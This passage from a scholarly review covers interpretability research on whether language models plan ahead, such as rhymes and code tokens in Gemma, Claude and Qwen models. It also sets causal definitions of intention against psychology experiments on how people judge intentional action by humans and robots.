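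In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues examined a variant of this task in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic. They found that representations of "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. The model normally ended the second line with "like a starving rabbit", but when they suppressed the representation of "rabbit", it ended the line with "a powerful habit".

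Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turn this experiment into a general definition. They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the activity of one layer. Let yₙ be the next word that the model will produce and yₘ a word that comes later. (Strictly, both are tokens.) The model is planning for yₘ while it predicts yₙ if a feature that is active at some earlier position meets two criteria:

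1. *Future-token encoding.* If one applies the model's own final step, which turns activity into scores for words, to the feature's direction, yₘ is among the K words with the highest scores. In the experiments, K was 10.
2. *Precursor influence.* If one subtracts a multiple of this direction from the model's activity at the earlier position and lets the model continue, then yₙ changes, at least one word between yₙ and yₘ changes, and yₘ no longer appears.

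Nainani and colleagues call it improvisation when a feature encodes yₘ but affects the output only immediately before yₘ. They don't classify a case if subtracting the feature makes the model produce nonsense, or if yₘ already occurs in the prompt, because the feature may then refer back to that occurrence.

They state four working assumptions:

1. If the model is planning for yₘ, then features related to yₘ are among those that help to produce yₙ.
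2. A feature that raises the score of yₘ is related to yₘ.
3. A plan affects the words on the way to its target.
4. Subtracting a feature suppresses the word or concept to which it is related.

The first assumption means that the method can find a plan only where it affects the next word. If a line would begin with "The" whichever of two rhymes the model had planned, the method would not detect the plan until the two possible lines diverged. The second assumption is doubtful for features that combine unrelated things. Nainani and colleagues found some such features that met both criteria even though only one of each feature's top ten words occurred later and the others had nothing to do with the task. The assumption also excludes plans that no single word expresses, such as a plan to end a story sadly. The fourth assumption fails when the subtraction disrupts the model more generally, which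 is why the researchers set aside nonsensical outputs.

Gemma-2-2B, the small Google model they studied, has 26 layers with about 16,000 features each, so a text of 100 words gives some 42 million combinations of layer, feature and position, which would take far too long to test one by one. They first look for a small set of combinations, usually 20,000 to 30,000, that preserves at least 60% of the model's prediction of the next word when they switch off all the others. They then keep the ones that encode a later word, group them by that word, and suppress each group as a whole. If a group meets the second criterion, they work backwards to find the earliest point at which the plan was active.

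### Rhymes and programs

Gemma-2-2B completed the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The line rhymes, but no feature met both criteria. One group of features responded to the sounds that the rhyme needed, and another to the idea of compulsion in "had to grab". Features for "habit" had an effect only at the last word. Gemma thus seems to have improvised the rhyme, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku planned it. A successful rhyme is therefore no evidence of planning, just as a short-sighted agent's optimal behaviour reveals little about its model of the world.

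Nainani and colleagues then applied the method to 60 short programming tasks that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma had solved. They could classify only 24 of them, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. In one task, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. When the model was predicting the comma before the sorting rule, a feature that promoted "1" was already active. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the rule, and the program failed its test.

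This case fits the definition, but the feature may have represented the instruction to use the second element rather than a word the model had already chosen. Another example, in which the task was to compute tetrahedral numbers, is more doubtful. The formula for these numbers contains the factor n + 2, and Nainani and colleagues trace the plan to write "2" back to a feature at the word "find", early in the instructions. That word comes before the instructions say which numbers to compute, and in a model of this kind the activity at one word cannot depend on later words. The feature's activity at "find" therefore can't have encoded a plan for this formula. Suppressing the feature did change the program, but perhaps by disturbing how the model processed the rest of the task.

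They also tested the base version of Gemma, which had not been trained to follow instructions. It solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. In the tetrahedral task, it had one feature that promoted the correct "2" and another that promoted a minus sign, and it wrote a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign feature, it wrote the right one. They conclude that the extra training improved the choice between plans but did not create the ability to plan. This conclusion is tentative because there were so few tasks, and the planning tasks may have been harder.

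### Information that a model has but does not use

A network may contain information about a later word without using it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) distinguish containing this information from using it in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, again with rhyming couplets. They call a state a "planning-compatible representation" if a probe can predict the coming rhyme from it much better than from states at other positions. They call it a "causally active planning site" if replacing it with the state from a couplet that has a different rhyme makes the model switch to that rhyme.

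They trained the probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on 200 others. In the largest model of each family, the probes predicted the rhyme considerably more accurately from the line break than from the first word of the second line. In the Gemma-3 family, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest. On ordinary text, by contrast, probes predicting eight words ahead did no better than guessing from word frequency. The models therefore seem to gather information about later words specifically for the rhyme.

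For the causal test, Ma and Rui used five pairs of first lines, such as one ending in "fright" and one in "fear", and sampled 20 completions for each. They replaced the model's state either at the last word of the first line or at the line break after it. The table shows how often the second line took the new rhyme when they replaced the state in all layers at once.

| Model | State replaced at the last word | State replaced at the line break |
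|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

The line break had a substantial effect only in Gemma-3-27B. In the other 13 models, the effect was at most 7%, even though probes could often decode the rhyme at the break. Those models appear to retrieve the rhyme from the line's last word each time they use it.

Replacing one layer at a time showed how Gemma-3-27B differs. In its early layers, the state at the last word determined the rhyme. Around layer 30 of 62, this effect dropped sharply and the state at the line break began to determine the rhyme instead, its effect peaking at 63% at layer 33. Ma and Rui traced the change to five attention heads, the components that carry information from one position to another. Passing the new rhyme through these five alone changed the rhyme in 57% of completions, while randomly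 chosen heads had no effect.

This experiment shows more clearly than a probe that the model uses the information, but it does not meet Nainani and colleagues' criteria. Ma and Rui checked whether the new line had the new rhyme, not whether it ended in a particular word. The state at the line break might therefore represent only that the line should rhyme with "fear", without the model having selected "appear". They also did not test whether the words in between led up to the ending.

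If the state at the line break has no effect, the model might still plan elsewhere, for instance by choosing the rhyme at the last word of the first line. Ma and Rui cite a 2026 study by Jim Maar and colleagues that found planning at that word in most open models with up to 30 billion parameters. They also concede that the state at the line break might matter only when researchers replace it with a different one.

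Researchers have found similar representations in game-playing systems. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues reported that Leela Chess Zero, a chess program, represents good moves up to three half-moves ahead. In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a system that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and identified internal states that encode the sequence of pushes needed to solve it. These cases are closer to the ordinary idea of a plan than a rhyme is, because the system represents a series of its own later actions. Nainani and colleagues object that such studies need probes designed for a single task and a lookahead distance fixed in advance.

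### Whether either kind of planning implies the other

Meeting the internal criteria does not imply commitment. A French speaker who is about to say "une petite maison" (a small house) needs to have the noun ready before she starts, because the article and adjective must agree with its gender. If something put the noun out of her mind, she might say "un petit jardin" (a small garden) instead. The target noun would disappear, and the article and adjective before it would change, so her representation of the noun meets both of Nainani and colleagues' criteria. But she has not committed to it in Bratman's sense, because she doesn't need a special reason to choose another noun and has not settled a question so that she can stop thinking about it.

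A system can also be committed to a plan without meeting the internal criteria. Suppose an AI system writes a list of tasks in a file and consults it before every step. If it keeps to the list, works out the details as it goes, and turns down requests that conflict with it, it does most of what Bratman expects of a planner. But its neural network need not have any feature that encodes a word from the fifth task while it works on the first.

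There is a weaker connection between commitment and internal causes. If an earlier decision affects a later one in a way that the agent's current beliefs and preferences do not explain, something must carry the effect. In the list example, the file does this. Deleting the fifth task would change what the system does later, so the entry is a cause of its behaviour, as Alice's plan is a cause of hers when she passes the café. Commitment therefore requires a cause that persists in the agent or its records, though not necessarily a feature for a particular word. Steady behaviour does not establish that such a cause exists, since the robot on its way to the shop would behave just as steadily if it had no plan and recalculated the best choice at every step.

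The second criterion may even miss the firmest plans. It requires the target to disappear when researchers suppress the feature that encodes it. But an agent that stored its plan in two places, or recovered it after an interruption, would still reach the target, and the feature would not count as part of a plan under this test. In the theories of conduct, persistence despite obstacles is a sign of commitment, and Creel and colleagues expect an agent to be inclined to try again if its attempt fails.

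These two demands are compatible if we distinguish disturbing an agent's circumstances from disturbing its plan. Suppose a model seems to have planned to end a line with "rabbit". To test commitment, an experimenter could force an awkward word into the middle of the line, making "habit" the easier ending, and see whether the model still ends with "rabbit". If it does, she could repeat the trial while suppressing every representation of "rabbit" she can find, to test whether the plan caused that ending. Nainani and colleagues, like Ma and Rui, altered only the models' internal states, so neither set of results shows how firmly the models keep to a plan.

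## How the definitions compare with people's judgements

The papers that define intention formally mostly test their definitions against their authors' intuitions about thought experiments involving trolleys, bombs and uncles. Psychologists have asked larger groups of people what an agent intended. Their answers fit the causal definitions fairly well when they are asked what someone acted to achieve, but often conflict with the definitions when they are asked what someone did intentionally.

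### Strangers and brothers on the tracks

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested their influence-diagram model against the judgements of 100 people recruited online. They read about Hank, who throws a switch that diverts a trolley from the main track to a side track. There were 11 set-ups, with one, two or five strangers or Hank's brother on each track. For each set-up, participants said whether throwing the switch was morally permissible, whether Hank threw it in order to kill those on the side track, and whether he threw it in order to spare those on the main track.

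An observer doesn't know what Hank wants, so the model starts by assigning probabilities to his possible desires. There is a 10% chance that he wants to kill as many people as possible. Otherwise, there is a 5% chance, separately for each track, that he wants the people on it dead. The model then discards the desires that would not have led him to throw the switch and applies the definition of intention to the rest.

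Without the random noise that the model adds to Hank's preferences, if he diverts the trolley from five strangers to one, the probability that he wanted to kill the one is 5%. If he diverts it from one stranger to five, still without the noise, the probability that he wanted to kill is 100%, because a well-meaning Hank would not have acted. The noise lowers this second probability in the full model. The model predicts whether people find the action permissible by giving a weight of 0.8 to the probability that Hank intended harm and 0.2 to the difference between lives saved and lives lost.

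The model's predictions correlated at 0.97 with participants' average answers. The model had five adjustable parameters, but a version with three did almost as well, at 0.95. In every set-up, participants were more likely to say that Hank acted in order to save people than in order to kill, although he did both.

The close fit tests the assumptions about Hank's desires more than the definition of intention. With one switch and two tracks, the definition implies that Hank intends to kill the people on the side track exactly when he wants them dead. A much simpler rule, that people intend whatever they want and bring about, would make the same predictions. The two rules differ on the looped track, where Hank needs the trolley to hit somebody he does not want to hurt. For that case, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues relied on an earlier finding that people consider throwing the switch less permissible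 than in the basic case, and did not ask people about intention.

They also invented a track with two switches. One person is on the main track, five are on the side track, and the second switch leads from the side track to an empty one. Their definition implies that somebody who throws the first switch as part of the best plan also intends to throw the second and to save all six people. They left this case for later experiments.

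### The chairman and the environment

In 1997, Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe concluded that people call an effect intentional only if the agent was trying to bring it about. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, withdrew this conclusion after an experiment with 78 people in a Manhattan park. Half of them read about a company chairman who hears that a new programme will raise profits and harm the environment. He says he doesn't care about harming the environment and only wants profit. The company starts the programme, which harms the environment. The other half read the same story with "help" in place of "harm".

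Most people said that the chairman intentionally harmed the environment in the first story, but that he did not intentionally help it in the second. Knobe found the same pattern when he asked 42 other people about a lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill, and whose order moves soldiers either into the line of fire or out of it. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, repeated the chairman experiment with a random sample of the German population and found an even larger difference between the answers to the two stories.

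| Experiment | Participants | Called the harm intentional | Called the help intentional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knobe, chairman | 78 | 82% | 23% |
| Knobe, lieutenant | 42 | 77% | 30% |
| Schmidt-Petri and colleagues, chairman | 2,295 | 90.5% | 7.5% |

*Acting Intentionally and the Side-Effect Effect* (2006) describes the same asymmetry in preschool children, who say that a character caused a bad side effect "on purpose" but not a good one. The asymmetry may not be universal. A Persian-language study, *سنجش تکرار پذیری اثر نوب* ("Testing the replicability of the Knobe effect"), gave 416 Iranian students eight harm stories and eight help stories and did not find the pattern in any of them. But it had only 26 students per story, so its estimates are much less precise than the German ones.

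The chairman wants only profit. He would still start the programme if the environment were going to suffer anyway, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that he does not intend to affect it. The 2015 definition and both of Ward and colleagues' definitions give the same result. If we read them as definitions of "intentionally", all four match most people's judgement of the help story but not of the harm story. Ashton's definition of oblique intent counts any sufficiently probable side effect, so it matches most people's judgement of the harm story but not of the help story. The same is true of the intention quotient, which is 1 in both stories if the effect occurs only when the programme goes ahead.

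Small changes to these definitions would not make them match people's judgements. The two stories have the same causal influence model, with the same decision, the same probabilities and a utility that depends only on profit. They differ only in whether the modeller labels one variable "harm" or "help". Any definition that uses only the model must therefore give the same answer for both.

### "Intentionally" and "in order to"

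One reply is that the causal definitions concern a different concept, because a person can do something intentionally without intending it. Bratman had already argued that agents sometimes bring about side effects intentionally. The philosopher Alfred Mele denied this but changed his mind in response to Knobe's paper. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also write that people bring about foreseen outcomes "intentionally" without intending all of them. *Intentionality and choice* (Ndubuisi and Byrne, 2013) includes the example of a dentist who hurts a patient during necessary surgery. People say that the dentist inflicts the pain intentionally, but it would be odd to say that the dentist operates in order to inflict it.

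The trolley experiment fits this reply, since participants answered questions about what Hank acted "in order to" achieve and did not treat every foreseen death as his purpose. But they were not asked whether he killed people intentionally, so the experiment does not compare "in order to" with "intentionally" in the same story.

If the reply is right, the chairman is not a counterexample to a definition of an agent's reasons. But the definitions then need careful wording. Ward and colleagues use the phrase "intentionally causes" for an agent's relation to an outcome, and the same phrase appears in the definition of deception. A juror deciding whether a company's system intentionally caused some harm might well answer as Knobe's participants did and count a side effect that the definition excludes.

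### Blame, badness and choice

Knobe suggested that the asymmetry might come from blame. On a scale from 0 to 6, his participants gave the agents an average of 4.8 for blame in the harm stories and 1.4 for praise in the help stories. Those who assigned more praise or blame were also more likely to call the effect intentional. Other researchers argued that people say "intentionally" because they want to express blame. *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?* (2010) draws on six studies to dispute that blame distorts these judgements.

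Ndubuisi and Byrne collected cases from earlier research in which people's judgements of intention don't match their judgements of blame or badness. People blame a drunk driver who loses control and injures a family, but don't say that he injured them intentionally. They say that a dentist intentionally harms a patient, but they don't blame the dentist. They also say that a town planner who increases unemployment by cleaning up toxic waste does so unintentionally, though they consider unemployment bad.

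Ndubuisi and Byrne's first experiment, with 60 students in Dublin, used two versions of the chairman story. In one, he runs a charity that saves people from starvation, and in the other, his programme affects only a rival's profits. Participants judged harm more intentional than help in both versions, so the asymmetry doesn't depend on a selfish goal having a morally serious side effect. Ndubuisi and Byrne propose that people see a real choice when a good goal has a bad side effect, but not when both effects are good. In a second experiment, the chairman either switched to a new programme or stayed with an old one. Participants judged the harm more intentional than the help when he switched, but there was no significant difference when he stayed. The researchers had predicted this because inaction looks less like a choice. However, the experiment had only 36 usable participants, so it could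 easily have missed a smaller difference.

A causal influence model does not represent this perceived lack of choice. The chairman can reject the programme in both stories, so the same alternative is available for the reference set, but an observer imagines him choosing it more readily in one story than in the other.

### Causal models of the observer

Two groups of psychologists have used causal models to describe how an observer makes such judgements. *A Causal Model of Intentionality Judgment* (Sloman, Fernbach and Ewing, 2012) links mental states, actions and consequences in a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of variables with probabilities attached. An observer can reason from effect to cause, such as from an action to the desire behind it, or from cause to effect, starting with the actor's character and dispositions.

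An invented example shows how upward reasoning could produce an asymmetry. Suppose half of all chairmen are callous and start every profitable programme, whether helpful or harmful. The others start every helpful programme but only one in ten harmful ones. A chairman who starts a harmful programme is then callous with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 0.91. The probability stays at 0.5 for one who starts a helpful programme. Sloman and colleagues predicted that people reason upwards only if they know the actor's main objective, and three experiments supported this. Their model fitted the judgements reasonably well with no adjustable parameters.

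Quillien and German (2021), in *A simple definition of ‘intentionally’*, propose that people think an agent did X intentionally if:

1. The agent's attitude towards X caused X.
2. It did so in the usual way. Attitudes and beliefs determine the expected utility of each action, the expected utilities determine the decision, and the decision leads to X.

An attitude is the value that the agent places on X, which may be positive, negative or zero. To judge whether the attitude caused X, people imagine how things might have gone differently, and normal alternatives come to mind more easily than strange ones. The more strongly the attitude is correlated with X across these alternatives, the more it counts as a cause.

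The causal definitions are based on what the agent would do, with the same preferences, if the outcome were guaranteed. Quillien and German instead vary the agent's attitude and ask whether the outcome would still have happened. People expect a chairman to care about the environment. If the chairman had cared enough, he would have rejected the harmful programme but still started the helpful one. His attitude therefore caused the harm but made no difference to the help.

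They tested the proposal in six studies. In the first, 195 people rated 19 sentences such as "Anne was sweating" and "Anne watered her new plants". One group rated how intentional each event was, and the other rated how much it depended on whether Anne wanted it. The two groups' average ratings had a correlation of 0.96. The other studies used more unusual cases. The table shows average agreement on a scale from 1 to 7, except for the chairman case, where the scale went up to 9.

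| Case | Participants in the study | The agent did it intentionally | The agent's attitude caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driver recognises her enemy and runs him over | 201 | 6.78 | 6.17 |
| On her way to buy a gun to kill him, she runs him over by accident | 201 | 2.76 | 3.48 |
| An agent succeeds against expectation | 66 | 4.64 | 4.88 |
| The chairman harms the environment | 198 | 7.26 | 7.23 |
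| The chairman helps the environment | 198 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| An employee asks a brain implant for cooler air | 263 | 5.26 | 5.22 |
| The implant detects the wish and acts by itself | 263 | 3.15 | 4.64 |

The accident resembles the story of the nervous driver and his uncle. Most people agree with the causal definitions that the woman did not kill her enemy intentionally, and that the implant's user needs to make a decision. In the third row, agents such as a bowler who thinks he has almost no chance of succeeding still get fairly high ratings, which supports Ashton's requirement that a definition allow intended results to be unlikely.

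A further study, with 133 people, poses a problem for the causal definitions even though its scenario involves nothing immoral. Two committee members vote at the same time on a professor's request for computers, and both vote yes. One almost always votes yes and the other almost always votes no. The request needs both votes in one version of the scenario and only one in the other.

| Votes needed | Usual yes-voter acted intentionally | Usual no-voter acted intentionally |
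|---|---|---|
| Both | 5.22 | 5.67 |
| One | 5.39 | 4.83 |

Suppose each member cares only about whether the professor gets the computers. If one vote is enough, neither vote makes a difference in the actual setting, because the other member has also voted yes, so neither member intentionally causes the professor to get the computers under Ward and colleagues' definition. If both votes are needed, both members intentionally cause it. But participants gave ratings above the midpoint of the scale in all four cases. Their answers are closer to how a court would probably judge Jones, who poisons Smith knowing that Smith would have died anyway.

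Quillien and German had predicted the smaller pattern in these numbers, in which the surprising vote seems more intentional if both votes are needed and less intentional if one is enough. Judgements of causation show the same reversal. The reversal counts against explanations that rely only on what an action reveals about desire, because participants thought the surprising vote revealed more about the voter's wishes in both versions but rated it as more intentional only when both votes were needed.

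The proposal does not fully explain how people judge lucky shots. In an earlier experiment by Knobe, only 28% of participants said that a poor marksman intentionally hit the bull's-eye with a wild shot, compared with 79% for an expert. But most people say that a poor marksman who kills his aunt with an equally lucky shot killed her intentionally. Quillien and German admit that current models of causal judgement do not clearly predict this, because luck should make his wish to kill her seem less of a cause of her death, while the immorality of the wish should make it seem more of one.

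If they are broadly right, "intentionally" describes a relation between an agent and an observer's expectations. Bob, who burned his garage for the insurance, would count as intentionally destroying his neighbour's car if the observer thinks he should have cared enough about the car to leave the garage alone. To represent this, a modeller would have to add the attitudes the observer considers normal and how readily each comes to mind.

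### Robots and chatbots

The causal definitions treat a person and a machine alike if they have the same model and utilities. People do not always do so, though they are willing to ascribe mental states to AI systems. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming in which most of a representative US sample ascribed some degree of conscious experience and other mental states to ChatGPT. Those who used it more often ascribed more. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that how language models are presented also affects these judgements. Participants watched videos that presented the models as machines, tools or companions, and then answered questions about 40 mental capacities, including having intentions.

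People are more hesitant when interpreting what an AI system has done. In the experiment behind *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025), participants read remarks that did not fit their context, and attributed more of them to misunderstanding when they thought an AI had made them than when they thought a person had. They thus treated the same remark as weaker evidence of a communicative intention when they believed it came from an AI.

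The side-effect stories allow a more direct comparison of criteria. People usually call bad side effects more intentional than good ones. In *You Did That on Purpose!*, a 2024 conference paper, they did so for a human and for an android, a robot that looks like a person. They did not do so for a humanoid robot, which has a roughly human shape but looks like a machine. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025) covers seven experiments with similar stories. When the stories described the agent's mental states, people made this distinction for a human but not for a robot, though they still held the robot more responsible for the bad effects.

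This suggests that people can treat a machine as responsible without applying the human criteria for "intentionally". *Folk Understanding of Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), a meta-analysis of psychological experiments, similarly concludes that people treat some AI systems as moral agents even when they do not see them as conscious or having free will.

However, the difference between humans and robots depends on the wording. When the researchers removed the descriptions of mental states and clarified the question about responsibility, people judged good side effects more intentional than bad ones for both humans and robots. The researchers suggest that people assume good motives unless the story rules them out. If so, participants were supplying utilities that the story left out, and an agent who seems to want a good effect may also intend it under the causal definitions. Knobe's story rules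 out a good motive because the chairman says he doesn't care about the effect.
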